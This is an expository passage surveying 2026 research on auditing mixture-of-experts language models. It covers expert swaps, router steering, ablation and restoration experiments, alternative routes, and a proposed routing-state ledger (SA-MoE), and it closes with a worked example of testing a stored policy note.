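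Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much later routing matters in two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. They gave both models multiple-choice questions and swapped experts at the last token of the prompt, in up to three layers. They then recorded how much the gap changed between the reference answer's score and that of the highest-scoring alternative. When they swapped experts in two or three layers, at least one later layer selected different experts in 91.5% of cases for Qwen3.6 and 83.5% for Gemma4.

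These switches spoil a common shortcut. Running every possible intervention is expensive, so researchers often estimate effects from derivatives, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes. Let $f(t)$ be the score gap when the layer's output is a blend of the original ($t=0$) and the version with the swapped expert ($t=1$), and let $\tau_j$ be the points at which a later router switches experts. Then

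$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \left[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\right].$$

Derivatives capture the integral but miss the sum of the jumps. If $f$ rises smoothly by 0.2 in total and drops by 0.5 when a later router switches, the true effect is −0.3, but the derivatives give +0.2. Sampling the derivatives at more points doesn't help. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of points from 5 to 20, the error hardly changed.

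Holding later expert choices fixed reduced the derivative method's average error from 0.055 to 0.0002 on Qwen3.6 and from 0.122 to 0.0014 on Gemma 4. The error fell largely because fixing the choices changes the effects being predicted. The effects kept over 90% of their average size, but individual effects changed much more. On Qwen3.6, the effect of a combination of swaps differed by 0.058 on average between the two versions, over half the average effect of 0.108. On Gemma 4, the difference was about a third of the average effect.

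Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates the effect of the switches from the model's own expert outputs and routing rules. It reduced the error by 60–63% on Qwen3.6 and 22–47% on Gemma 4, depending on the set of questions. They then used it to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations. On Qwen3.6 it identified 79% of them, compared with 63% for the derivative method and 69% for adding up the measured effects of the single swaps. An auditor who had tested each of those swaps separately and without error would therefore still have missed nearly a third of the most influential combinations.

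Testing combinations directly soon becomes impractical, because Kimi K3's expert choices for a single token form more than a million pairs. The predictor does not yet solve this, since it takes more compute than running the swaps it predicts.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

*What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) tests whether the model behaves differently when its tokens are forced onto paths like those Ye and colleagues observed.

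To build a path for religion, for example, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through Qwen3-30B-A3B. At each layer, they noted which expert most often had the highest score. While the model wrote new text, they then added a constant $s$, usually 8, to that expert's router score:

$$\tilde r_j = \begin{cases} r_j + s & \text{if } j \text{ is the target expert,}\\ r_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

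The router still chose the other seven experts. Nothing else in the layer changed, so any difference in the output had to come from the choice of experts and their weights. For comparison, Athmaram and colleagues forced tokens onto random paths using the same constant.

In Python code, a colon can introduce a type, as in "total: int", and the model normally continues with a type. Forcing the colon onto the path that colons take in clock times raised the share of digits in the output from 0.087 to 0.792. On a random path, the share was 0.018. One continuation began "188108824081", so the path made the model write digits but not necessarily sensible times.

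The results for religion were different. Athmaram and colleagues built the path from Chinese words and measured English ones, so that the model could not succeed by repeating the words that defined the path. On 60 neutral prompts such as "Let me tell you about", the probability of a religious word as the next token was about seven times as high as on a random path, and 12 times as high for a separate list of religious words. But the text the model wrote barely changed, because the probability on the first list rose only from 0.12% to 0.83%. Money words followed the same pattern, becoming 3.6 times as probable as on the random path but making up about 1% of the text either way.

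The researchers suspect the difference arises because writing one digit makes a model more likely to write another. Forcing only the first token onto the clock-time path raised the share of digits to 0.21, and forcing the first four raised it to 0.60. This supports their explanation for digits, but they did not run the matching test for religious words.

Whether a shift in probability matters depends on the claim being audited. If a model answers a million users and the probability of a harmful word rises from 0.12% to 0.83% per answer, the expected number of harmful answers rises from 1,200 to 8,300. Someone who read 60 of those answers would probably see no harmful ones. An auditor checking the claim that a model almost never produces such a word should therefore examine its probabilities as well as samples of its text. An applicant's loan score can fall from 640 to 625 without changing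 the decision, but the fall still violates a one-point limit on changes to the score.

The main caveat is that forcing gives an expert far more weight than it normally has. If the router would have selected an expert with a weight of 0.008, adding 8 to its score multiplies its odds by $e^8$, or about 2,981, and raises its weight to 0.96. The forced experts in the experiments received about this weight. An expert that naturally ranks first in its layer has a weight of about 0.42.

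Athmaram and colleagues therefore repeated the religion test with smaller weights. At a weight of 0.42, religious words were still 3.5 times as probable as in the unmodified model, although the result on the separate word list was not statistically significant. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts did not produce the effect at any weight, so the expert's identity mattered too. Both weights were somewhat higher in practice because the model rescaled them afterwards.

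A path's name also doesn't reliably indicate its effect. Of nine concepts, only religion and money had strong effects, law had a weak one, and the other six had no reliable effect. Forcing tokens onto the nature path made religious words more likely and nature words less likely. Effects also varied between models. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the religion path made religious words 3.2 times as likely as a random path did, but in DeepSeek-V2-Lite it did not make them more likely.

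### Removing experts the router chose

Forcing a path can change the output. Athmaram and colleagues also tested the effect of removing one expert that the model had selected itself, at one layer, and compared it with the effect of removing another expert at the same layer. They used 64 new prompts per concept. For religion, removing the target expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the control. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less, so the data are also consistent with no difference. With more closely matched controls, the difference was 0.09 points, again within the margin of error.

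The model may have compensated for the missing expert, or the expert may have contributed little. The researchers call the test inconclusive and suggest removing whole paths next. That might have larger effects, since Wang, Fayyaz and Peng changed the length of a model's reasoning by suppressing many experts at once.

Developers sometimes shrink MoE models by deleting the experts that seem least important according to routing statistics, such as how often the router selects them. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four such statistics at five layers in each of three models, for a total of 60 combinations. For each combination, they took 200 tokens and removed the running expert with the highest value of the statistic, then put it back and removed the one with the lowest. If the statistic tracked importance, removing the high-ranked expert should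 harm next-token prediction more than removing the low-ranked one.

None of the 60 combinations passed the significance tests. Engmann and colleagues also ranked experts by their routing weight for the individual token, and this ranking predicted the damage in the final layer of OLMoE. The effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.37). They treat this result as evidence that their test could have detected a real effect. But one of the 60 combinations, in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, had an almost identical interval (0.08 to 0.36), which they discounted because a second statistical test gave a weaker result. The study is good evidence that general routing statistics are little help in predicting which expert matters for a given token, but it does not rule out small effects.

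They also removed several experts at once from a single layer of OLMoE, starting with the most heavily weighted. In the layers they tested among the first ten, removing seven of the eight routed experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, so the probability of the actual next token typically fell by at most about 8%. In the final layer, where no later layer could compensate for the loss of the experts, the same removal cut that probability by about 35%.

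Engmann and colleagues attribute the small effects in earlier layers to redundancy, but one layer's experts may instead add little to the hidden state. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The more important limitation for an auditor is that the reported effects are averages over Wikipedia text. If removing an expert moves one loan score in a thousand by 20 points and leaves the rest alone, the lender's claim is false even though the average change is only 0.02 points.

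Larger effects appear when researchers adjust many experts throughout a task. In *What Gets Activated* (2026), Hu, Li and colleagues distinguish domain experts, which the router selects often and with high certainty for a kind of task, from driver experts, which have a large influence on the output. To find the drivers, they perturbed each expert's router score and measured how far the model's probabilities moved from the original distribution $P$ to a new one $Q$:

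$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This measure is zero if nothing changes. It also includes changes among words unrelated to the claim under audit. Hu and colleagues describe it as a proxy, not a complete causal measure.

Hu and colleagues then weakened either the domain experts or the driver experts by multiplying their router scores by a factor below 1, such as 0.8, while the models labelled emotions in dialogue. DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 55.6% with weaker domain experts and to 51.5% with weaker drivers. The researchers conclude that the drivers matter more, but the order was reversed in Mixtral, where accuracy fell from 51.4% to 43.1% with weaker domain experts and to 44.1% with weaker drivers. In Mixtral, the experts chosen by observing the router thus mattered about as much as those chosen by intervention.

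### Restoring one expert's contribution

Restoration experiments test whether a particular expert can bring back an answer that the model has lost. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", where the model should prefer "Virginia" to a false alternative such as "Milan". They weakened this preference by adding random noise to the vectors for the prompt's subject, then restored parts of the original run to see how much of the preference returned.

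For an expert $e$, let $c_e$ be the difference between the layer's output with and without that expert, keeping the other experts and their weights as they were. Lu and colleagues added

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{original}) - c_e(\text{noised})$$

to the layer's output in the noised run, at the last token of the prompt. They used one half of their prompts to choose a layer and an expert and the other half to test them.

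In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, they chose expert 69 in layer 44. Restoring the layer's whole MoE output raised the score gap between the true and false answers by 0.90, and restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, or 51% as much. Other experts that ran in the same layer restored far less on average. The true answer became more probable in 67% of the test cases but never became the model's top prediction, so this effect did not change the generated text either.

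The router selected expert 69 for 116 of the 128 test prompts, so an auditor can learn almost nothing about which answer the model was recalling from the fact that this expert ran. The expert's output was much more specific, since the score gap did not recover at all when Lu and colleagues inserted the contribution from a different prompt. To trace a recalled fact, an auditor would need the expert's output vector as well as the routing log.

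Mixtral, which runs two of eight experts in each layer, gave a different result. The single expert the same procedure selected restored less than other experts that ran in its layer, but the two experts the router had chosen for a prompt restored more together than other pairs. Restoring a layer's output therefore does not imply that one expert is responsible. Lu and colleagues warn that the effects hold only under the observed routing. The effects do not show where the model stores a fact, or what it would do if the router could choose a replacement.

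### Routes the model did not take

Researchers can also compare the router's whole set of experts with other sets of the same size, instead of changing one expert. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* does this using Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to mathematics problems. At each token, the researchers replaced the eight chosen experts in one layer with each of 32 alternative sets, drawn from the 32 experts with the highest scores, and reran the rest of the model. They then compared the probabilities that the different routes gave to the next token of the correct solution.

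| Average probability across the alternative routes | Share of tokens | Real route | Best of the 33 routes | Real route is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

These results are for the last layer. The choice of route hardly mattered for most tokens, because nearly every route predicted them almost perfectly. For the hardest tokens, the best route raised the probability by 20 percentage points. Part of that gap is inevitable, since the best of 33 routes will beat a typical one even if the differences are random. A more informative result is that the real route was the best for only 0.8% of the hardest tokens, compared with the 3% expected from picking a route at random. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

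The training method probably explains this. The loss depends only on the experts that ran, so its derivative with respect to an unselected expert's router score is zero. Training can adjust the weights within the chosen set, but the gradient doesn't directly measure whether another set would have predicted the token better. The claim that a model used an expert because it was the best one for the token therefore needs separate evidence.

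Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, seem at first to disagree, because they found that real routes fit their tokens better than alternatives. They summarised the hidden states that each expert usually receives as a 128-dimensional space. For each token, they then calculated how much of its hidden state lay outside the combined spaces of the selected experts. Alternative sets with the same number of experts and similar overall workloads left 1% to 90% more of the hidden state outside. This held in all 18 layers the researchers tested, across six models.

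The two results are compatible. The mathematics study restricted the alternatives to experts that the router had scored highly for the token, but Tian and colleagues did not. A router can reliably reject unsuitable experts and still choose poorly among the plausible ones. Tian and colleagues also measured how well a route fits a hidden state rather than how well it predicts the next token.

Tian and colleagues show that changing the whole route can make a comparison between experts misleading. Suppose the first expert on the real route accounts for 60% of a token's hidden state, and the second accounts for a quarter of the remaining 40%. On another route, the first expert accounts for only 20%, and the second accounts for a third of the remaining 80%. The second expert on the real route looks worse, but it had less left to explain, and the first expert may already have covered most of what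 it would have explained. In 39 comparisons across three models, later experts on the real route always looked worse than their counterparts when the researchers changed the whole route. When they kept the earlier experts the same and changed only the expert being tested, the selected expert did better in all 39.

An expert can improve predictions even if it receives hidden states similar to another expert's, so an auditor should not dismiss it as redundant on that basis. With routing held fixed, adding the next selected expert improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 tests, and the other 15 were inconclusive. The improvement was usually largest for the experts the router ranked highest.

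### Interchangeable routers and indispensable experts

If other routes often work as well as the real one, the router's design might not matter much either. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tested this by training small language models (76 to 84 million parameters) on Wikipedia text. Most used geometric routing, which gives each token and expert a position in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. The five main designs differed in details like whether a token went to 12 experts at once or to four in each of three rounds.

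They compared the models by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

| Routing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Five geometric designs, three runs each | 33.93–34.72 |
| Random positions, frozen before training | 35.03 |
| A fixed rule with no learning | 36.04 |
| Standard linear router | 32.76 |
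| Geometric router with as many parameters as the linear one | 33.14 |

Frozen random routing came within about 1.1 points of the best of the five designs. But when Ternovtsii and Bilak set the experts' outputs to zero in two trained models, perplexity rose from 33.9 to 494.5 in one and from 34.6 to 846.9 in the other. The experts matter, even though many ways of assigning tokens to them work nearly equally well.

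Both can be true because the experts learn along with the rest of the network. If similar tokens keep going to the same experts, those experts can learn to process them, even if the original assignment was random. After training, the network depends on the assignment it learned with. For example, swapping experts 3 and 7 in a standard MoE layer, along with their rows in the router's matrix, leaves the network's computation unchanged, but swapping only the experts sends tokens to experts that never learned to process them.

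Two further results support this explanation. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained the same design twice from different random starting points and compared the words that the experts promoted. The most closely matched experts across the two models shared far more words than chance would predict, although their weights were no more alike than random vectors. They also made a trained three-round model reuse its first-round experts in every round. Perplexity rose from 34.6 to 37.3, even though the model had already been using nearly the same experts each time.

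These models are tiny by current standards, and the random and fixed-rule versions had only one training run each. Equal perplexity also doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. The design with the best perplexity did worst on two of three other benchmarks, although all the models scored close to chance on these.

In their companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak examined individual experts in the trained models. Each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction back, so the researchers could list the words each expert makes more likely. About 15% of the experts had a clear theme, such as European capitals, and 65% were moderately polysemantic. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing expert 420 in layer 6 lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

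In another test, blocking one geographic expert made geographic words 23% less likely, and blocking one expert for words about time made those words 34% less likely. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because, with 1,024 experts per layer and about a dozen selected for each token, a random expert would rarely have run anyway. A stricter control would remove another expert that had run, as Athmaram and colleagues did. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them on the test prompts.

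Ternovtsii and Bilak also found that steering tokens towards two experts in the same layer can interfere strongly. Pushing tokens towards the time expert alone raised the probability of time words by 567%. When they also pushed tokens towards a geographic expert in the same layer, the increase was only 41%. When the second expert was instead a number expert in a different layer, the increase was 513%. They attribute the interference to the steering method, which changes a token's position relative to every expert in the layer being steered.

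It is unclear how far the findings about single experts carry over to large models, whose experts each read and write many directions. Training runs also differ, so if a lender retrains its network, a function that the auditor had traced to one expert may move to another. The auditor would then have to find it again before relying on the earlier result.

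## A router that keeps a record of earlier influences

A standard mixture-of-experts (MoE) model does not record the influences that researchers look for when they intervene on it. Javat and Kazakov (2026) tried building such a record into the network in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*. In their design, SA-MoE (scratchpad-augmented MoE), every router reads a small vector that earlier layers have written to. Anyone who saves the writes can later calculate how much each write contributed to one expert's lead over another.

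### Routers that pass information forward

The idea of linking routers across layers is older, and its purpose was better performance. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Recurrent Router for Mixture-of-Experts*, gave the routers a shared memory. At layer $i$, the router compresses the hidden state to 128 numbers and combines them with the memory $h_{i-1}$ from the layer before:

$$h_i = (1-z_i)\odot\tilde h_i + z_i\odot h_{i-1}.$$

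Here $\tilde h_i$ is the proposed new content, $z_i$ holds numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old content to keep, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The router scores the experts from $h_i$ alone, while the experts take the ordinary hidden state as input.

On a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, this router reduced the error from 1.128 to 1.116 bits per character. The error was 1.123 when the router didn't pass its memory between layers. Some of the benefit came from training rather than from the information in the memory. When Qiu and colleagues passed the memory forward but stopped the training signal from flowing back through it, the error rose to 1.133, which was worse than with a standard router.

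One could log how the memory changes at each layer, and the changes would add up exactly to its final value, but they would be awkward to interpret. If the old value is 2, the proposed value is 0 and $z_i$ is 0.5, the new value is 1. The logged change for this layer is −1, although the layer only erased half of what an earlier layer had stored.

Other designs link routing decisions differently. The router in *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) attends to saved outputs of earlier layers. The image generator in *Functional Cross-layer Experts Routing for One-step Diffusion Distillation* (2026) adds a memory term to ordinary expert scores. In *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026), a routing memory passes from token to token instead of from layer to layer.

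### The routing ledger

SA-MoE also adds a memory term to the ordinary scores. Let $x_\ell$ be a token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $s_\ell$ its routing state, a vector of 128 numbers that starts at zero. The router's scores are

$$z_\ell = W_x^\ell x_\ell + W_s^\ell s_\ell.$$

The two experts with the highest scores run, along with one shared expert. None of them reads $s_\ell$. The layer then computes a proposed write $u_\ell$ from the shared expert's representation of the token, with every number between −1 and 1, and adds it to the state:

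$$s_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{clip}(s_\ell + u_\ell,\,-5,\,5).$$

The clip function cuts off anything beyond −5 or 5. The ledger therefore stores the change that took place, $\Delta s_\ell = s_{\ell+1} - s_\ell$, and not the proposal. Since the state starts at zero, its value at a later layer $L$ is the sum of all earlier changes. The state's contribution to expert $a$'s lead over expert $b$ splits in the same way:

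$$(W_{s,a}^L - W_{s,b}^L)^\top s_L = \sum_{\ell<L} (W_{s,a}^L - W_{s,b}^L)^\top \Delta s_\ell.$$

Each term on the right is one layer's entry in the ledger. In the trained models, the entries added up to the total to within 0.000004, and the difference was rounding error.

Suppose three layers have written to the state before the router at layer 4 chooses between experts A and B.

| Source | Contribution to A's lead over B |
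|---|---|
| Write at layer 1 | +0.9 |
| Write at layer 2 | −0.4 |
| Write at layer 3 | +0.3 |
| Routing state in total | +0.8 |
| Ordinary hidden state | −1.1 |
| Final lead | −0.3 |

The router selects B. The ledger's three entries are exact, but they add up to a lead for A, so an auditor who read only the ledger would expect A. B wins because of the −1.1, which the ledger does not break down. In the loan network, that number could include the effect of the applicant's town.

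The ledger also doesn't trace what produced each entry, such as what the shared expert read from the hidden state to produce the write at layer 1. It stops at the router, so it doesn't record what expert B does with the token.

### A controlled trial

Javat and Kazakov built their models from two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-3-270M. They replaced every feed-forward layer with 16 routed experts and one shared expert, all copied from the original layer. They then randomised about half of each routed expert's weights so that the copies could develop differently. The resulting models had about 1.4 billion parameters, and they trained each one on another 31 billion tokens of web text, Python code and mathematics.

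Each family had three versions: SA-MoE, an ordinary MoE model with no routing state, and a model in which each write replaced the state instead of adding to it, so routers received only the latest write. Training every version from three different random seeds gave 18 models in total.

The state increased the calculations per token by 0.62% for SmolLM2 and 0.34% for Gemma. The time to process one text of 2,048 tokens rose from 117 to 141 milliseconds on SmolLM2 but fell from 94 to 83 milliseconds on Gemma, which suggests that details of the software affected running time more than the extra arithmetic did.

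Javat and Kazakov decided in advance to accept perplexity up to 1% higher than the ordinary model's and an average score on four benchmarks up to one percentage point lower. SmolLM2 met both limits, with perplexity 0.19% higher and a benchmark average 0.05 points lower. Gemma met the perplexity limit, but its benchmark result was inconclusive. Its average fell by 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from 1.66 points lower to 1.35 points higher, so the true loss could exceed the limit.

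### How much the routers use the state

A record of earlier influences would be useless if the state didn't affect routing. To check, Javat and Kazakov set the state's contribution to a router's scores to zero, left the hidden state unchanged, and tested whether the router would still select the same two experts. The pair changed in 87.6% of decisions on SmolLM2 and 69.9% on Gemma. Halving the contribution changed the pair in about 29% and 35% of decisions, respectively.

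The routers clearly depend on the state, but these percentages don't show how much the model's output would change. Javat and Kazakov did not run the rest of the model in this test, and a different pair of experts often produces a similar output. Setting the contribution to zero may also remove more than information about the token. If the state always favours the same few experts, whatever the text, removing that constant preference could change many choices. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the related point in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that zeroing a component removes an amount of signal that varies from one prompt to the next.

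Routers also relied heavily on a state that kept only the latest write. Removing its contribution changed the selected pair of experts in about 72% of decisions on SmolLM2 and 58% on Gemma. To test what the longer history adds, Javat and Kazakov trained probes to predict, from the state alone, which expert would rank first four or eight layers later. Probes on the accumulated state were more accurate than probes on the latest write, by 19.4 percentage points on SmolLM2 (95% interval 13.2 to 25.6) and 12.2 on Gemma (5.4 to 18.9). The gain appeared in all six pairs of training runs.

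Some gain of this kind is expected, because an accumulating state still contains most of what it held four layers earlier. In an older SmolLM2 model, the accumulated state was also over four times as large as the latest-write state, and about a third of its numbers had reached the limit of −5 or 5. Javat and Kazakov acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of accumulation from that of size.

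They also report that over 90% of the ledger's total, ignoring plus and minus signs, came from writes other than the most recent one. This is not strong evidence of long memory, because the routers they examined had between 5 and 22 earlier writes to draw on. If every write had contributed equally, the older ones would have supplied about 92% of the total on SmolLM2 and 88% on Gemma, close to the measured values of 91.7% and 90.3%. The most recent write therefore has about the same weight as the average older one.

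### Exact contributions and causal importance

A ledger entry records how much a write directly added to the margin, with everything else held fixed. A write's causal importance is how much the margin would change if the write were removed and the rest of the network responded. In the worked example, deleting the −0.4 entry turns B's lead of 0.3 into a lead of 0.1 for A. But without that write, the router at layer 3 might choose a different expert, whose output might change the hidden state's contribution from −1.1 to −2.5. If the other two writes stayed the same, B would then win by 1.3, so removing a write that the ledger correctly records as favouring B would increase B's lead.

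Clipping can make a layer's ledger entry differ from the effect of removing its write, even when the choice of expert stays the same. Suppose one number in the state is capped at 5 and stands at 4.8, of which 0.5 came from layer 2. Layer 6's update would add 0.7, but the cap allows only 0.2, so the ledger records 0.2 for layer 6. Without layer 2's write, the number would have been 4.3, and layer 6's full 0.7 would still have brought it to 5. Layer 2's entry of 0.5 is correct, but removing its write would not have changed the final number.

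Researchers had already found this problem in ordinary language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model contributed directly to the predicted token's score, then replaced the layer's output with one from another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though the replacement might also have disrupted later layers. In some cases, a later attention layer increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which an attention head adds 0.5 to the right answer's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the remaining 0.3 counts as self-repair.

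Ahmad and colleagues argue that this need not involve any repair. Perhaps a later component always subtracts 0.3 in response to the head's 0.5. Removing the head then removes the subtraction as well, and the net loss is 0.2. They tested this idea on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect, and varied those neurons' signal $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component $r$ closely followed a straight line,

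$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope $\gamma_r$, meaning they had been opposing the signal all along, and 16 had a reliably positive one. A component that switched on only after a loss would have produced a bend in the line. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small on a second task, naming the person who receives an object. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. These results give a concrete reason why a component's direct contribution can differ widely from the effect of removing it.

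Javat and Kazakov measured the difference for their ledger. They picked 96 routing decisions per family and examined the margin between the second-ranked expert, which ran, and the third, which did not. For one training run of each family, they removed each earlier write in turn and let the model recompute everything that followed, for a total of 3,120 interventions. They checked how well three scores, calculated without any intervention, predicted the size of the effects.

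| Score for each write | Rank correlation with effects, SmolLM2 | Rank correlation with effects, Gemma | Found the most influential write, SmolLM2 | Found the most influential write, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the write | 0.19 | 0.34 | 14% | 52% |
| Ledger entry, ignoring its sign | 0.37 | 0.82 | 25% | 80% |
| Gradient times write | 0.77 | 0.89 | 77% | 84% |

The last score uses the gradient of the margin $m$ with respect to the state just after the write:

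$$\left|\left(\nabla_{s_{\ell+1}} m\right)^\top \Delta s_\ell\right|.$$

As long as no number reaches the limit, this gradient contains the same router weights as the ledger, plus terms for every indirect route through the layers in between. These extra terms are why it predicts the effect of removing a write better than the ledger does. It still misses the sudden jumps when a later router switches experts. On SmolLM2, an auditor who trusted the largest ledger entry would have named the wrong write in three of four decisions.

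Writes with large entries affect the model. Removing the write with the largest entry moved the audited margin by an average of 0.28 on SmolLM2 and 0.43 on Gemma. The effect on the predicted next token was small. Measured by KL divergence, it was about the same as changing a 50% probability to 53% on SmolLM2 and 59% on Gemma.

### Finding the same influences without a ledger

An auditor can also trace routing across layers in models that were never built for it. The method of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, uses the fact that the hidden state is itself a sum. If $g$ is the row of router weights for one expert, that expert's score at layer $\ell$ is

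$$g\cdot N(x_0) + \sum_{c\le\ell} g\cdot N(a_c) + \sum_{c<\ell} g\cdot N(m_c),$$

where $x_0$ is the original token vector, $a_c$ and $m_c$ are the outputs of the attention and MoE layers, and $N$ is the rescaling that the model applied before the router. Li and colleagues keep the scaling factor from the real run, so the parts add up to the full score. Applied to the worked example, this method would also break down the −1.1.

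A component's influence on a router can be measured by the variance of the amounts it adds to the experts' scores. If a component adds 2 to every expert's score, the variance is zero and the ranking stays the same. In four released models, including Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the outputs of earlier MoE layers usually influenced routing more than attention did. The token's original vector mattered mainly in the first few layers.

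A few experts influenced routing unusually far ahead, including expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 of OLMoE, which both affected it many layers later. When Li and colleagues set the layer-1 expert's output to zero, the strong influence of layer 4 disappeared too, which suggests that the layer-1 expert activates the layer-4 expert. This is better causal evidence than their other check, in which they subtracted each layer-1 expert's share from later router scores. They found that high-variance experts changed the rankings most, but that result is partly arithmetic, because the variance and the ranking changes are calculated from the same shares.

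Javat and Kazakov ran a version of Li and colleagues' method on their ordinary MoE models. Its scores had an average rank correlation with intervention effects of 0.57 on SmolLM2 and 0.62 on Gemma, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 for a gradient-based score. Ranking components by output size did about as well as the method, at 0.66 and 0.60. These values aren't directly comparable with the ledger's, because the method scores whole layer outputs and the ledger scores writes.

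The hidden state also predicts future routing about as well as the special routing state. Within the SA-MoE models, Javat and Kazakov trained probes on a learned 128-number summary of the ordinary hidden state. With a million training examples, these probes correctly predicted the top expert 83.4% of the time on SmolLM2 and 84.1% on Gemma, averaged over predictions one, four and eight layers ahead. Probes on the routing state reached 81.2% and 77.4%. With only 10,000 examples, the routing-state probes did slightly better on SmolLM2 but still worse on Gemma.

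Other researchers have found the same kind of signal in ordinary models, often because they want to load experts into memory before the router selects them. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that hidden states change smoothly enough across layers to help predict routing. But *SeqMoE* (2026) notes that methods relying on this similarity between layers quickly lose accuracy beyond one to three layers. In a very large model tested in *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026), a simple predictor looking one layer ahead identified 64.7% of the selected experts overall, with a range of 1% to 84% across layers.

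### Uses of a built-in record

The ledger still has practical advantages. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the saved writes take up 15 megabytes on SmolLM2 and 9 on Gemma. With these and the router weights, an auditor can later ask about any two experts at any layer without running the model again. Gradient scores need a separate calculation for each decision. In a small timing test on SmolLM2, running the model and recording the ledger took 0.25 seconds, while computing gradients for four decisions took 3.2 seconds. Li and colleagues' method also avoids gradients, but it has to save the outputs of many more components, which took 0.75 seconds to record and another 0.15 to score.

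The design of SA-MoE also defines the events in advance as writes to the state, and the equations determine how much of the state's contribution comes from each write. Researchers who analyse an ordinary model must choose whether to divide it into layers, experts or neurons, and many explanations can fit the same network. In SA-MoE, an auditor can delete any single write and rerun the model. Because the experts never read the state, the state can affect the output only by changing which experts run and with what weights.

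This makes some narrow claims easy to test. For example, a developer might claim that in a given set of decisions, no single write contributed more than 0.5 to the margin between the last expert chosen and the first one left out. The ledger can be used to check this exactly. It can also be used to find the decisions in which the state put the chosen expert ahead of the one left out, because in those decisions the state's contribution exceeds the final margin. It can't be used to test the lender's claim about postcodes, because it does not cover the hidden state.

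Developers also have to build the record into the model, because SA-MoE's routers had to learn to use their state during training. Li and colleagues' method, by contrast, works on any open MoE model with the standard kind of router, including models whose developers never considered an audit. Javat and Kazakov have tested SA-MoE only on models with 16 routed experts per layer, and they do not claim that it makes a model safer.

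## What reads and writes to a structured memory show

The ledger in SA-MoE covers only a small state used for routing. Other memories hold content that the model can use in its answer, such as facts, documents or notes from earlier conversations. Some of these memories, like Engram tables, are inside the network, while others are stored outside it and a search program copies parts of them into the prompt. A model can also use its own written reasoning as a memory by referring back to it while it works towards an answer.

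| Memory | What a log can contain |
|---|---|
| Inside the network | The rows the network read, their weights or gates, and the vector it added to the hidden state |
| Beside the model | The search query, the entries it returned and the text that went into the prompt |
| Written reasoning | Every token the model wrote |

An auditor who wants to explain an answer by pointing to a stored entry needs to show that the model read the entry, that its content affected the output, and that the weights would not have produced the same answer without it. A log usually shows only whether the model read the entry.

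### Deleting and swapping one stored fact

Suppose the lender runs an assistant that answers customers' questions from a store of policy notes. One note gives the maximum first loan as $20,000. The lender has also published this limit on its website for years, so the model may have learned it in training. A customer asks about the limit, the log shows that the search returned the note, and the assistant answers "$20,000".

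The auditor reruns the question several times, each time with a different version of the note, and records the probabilities of two answers. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| State of the note | Probability of "$20,000" | Probability of "$35,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Deleted | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Replaced by an unrelated note | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Changed to $35,000 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
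| Original, with a different note deleted | 0.94 | 0.01 |

If $a$ is the original value and $b$ the new one, the effects of deleting and swapping are

$$D = P(a \mid a \text{ stored}) - P(a \mid \text{deleted}), \qquad S = P(b \mid b \text{ stored}) - P(b \mid a \text{ stored}).$$

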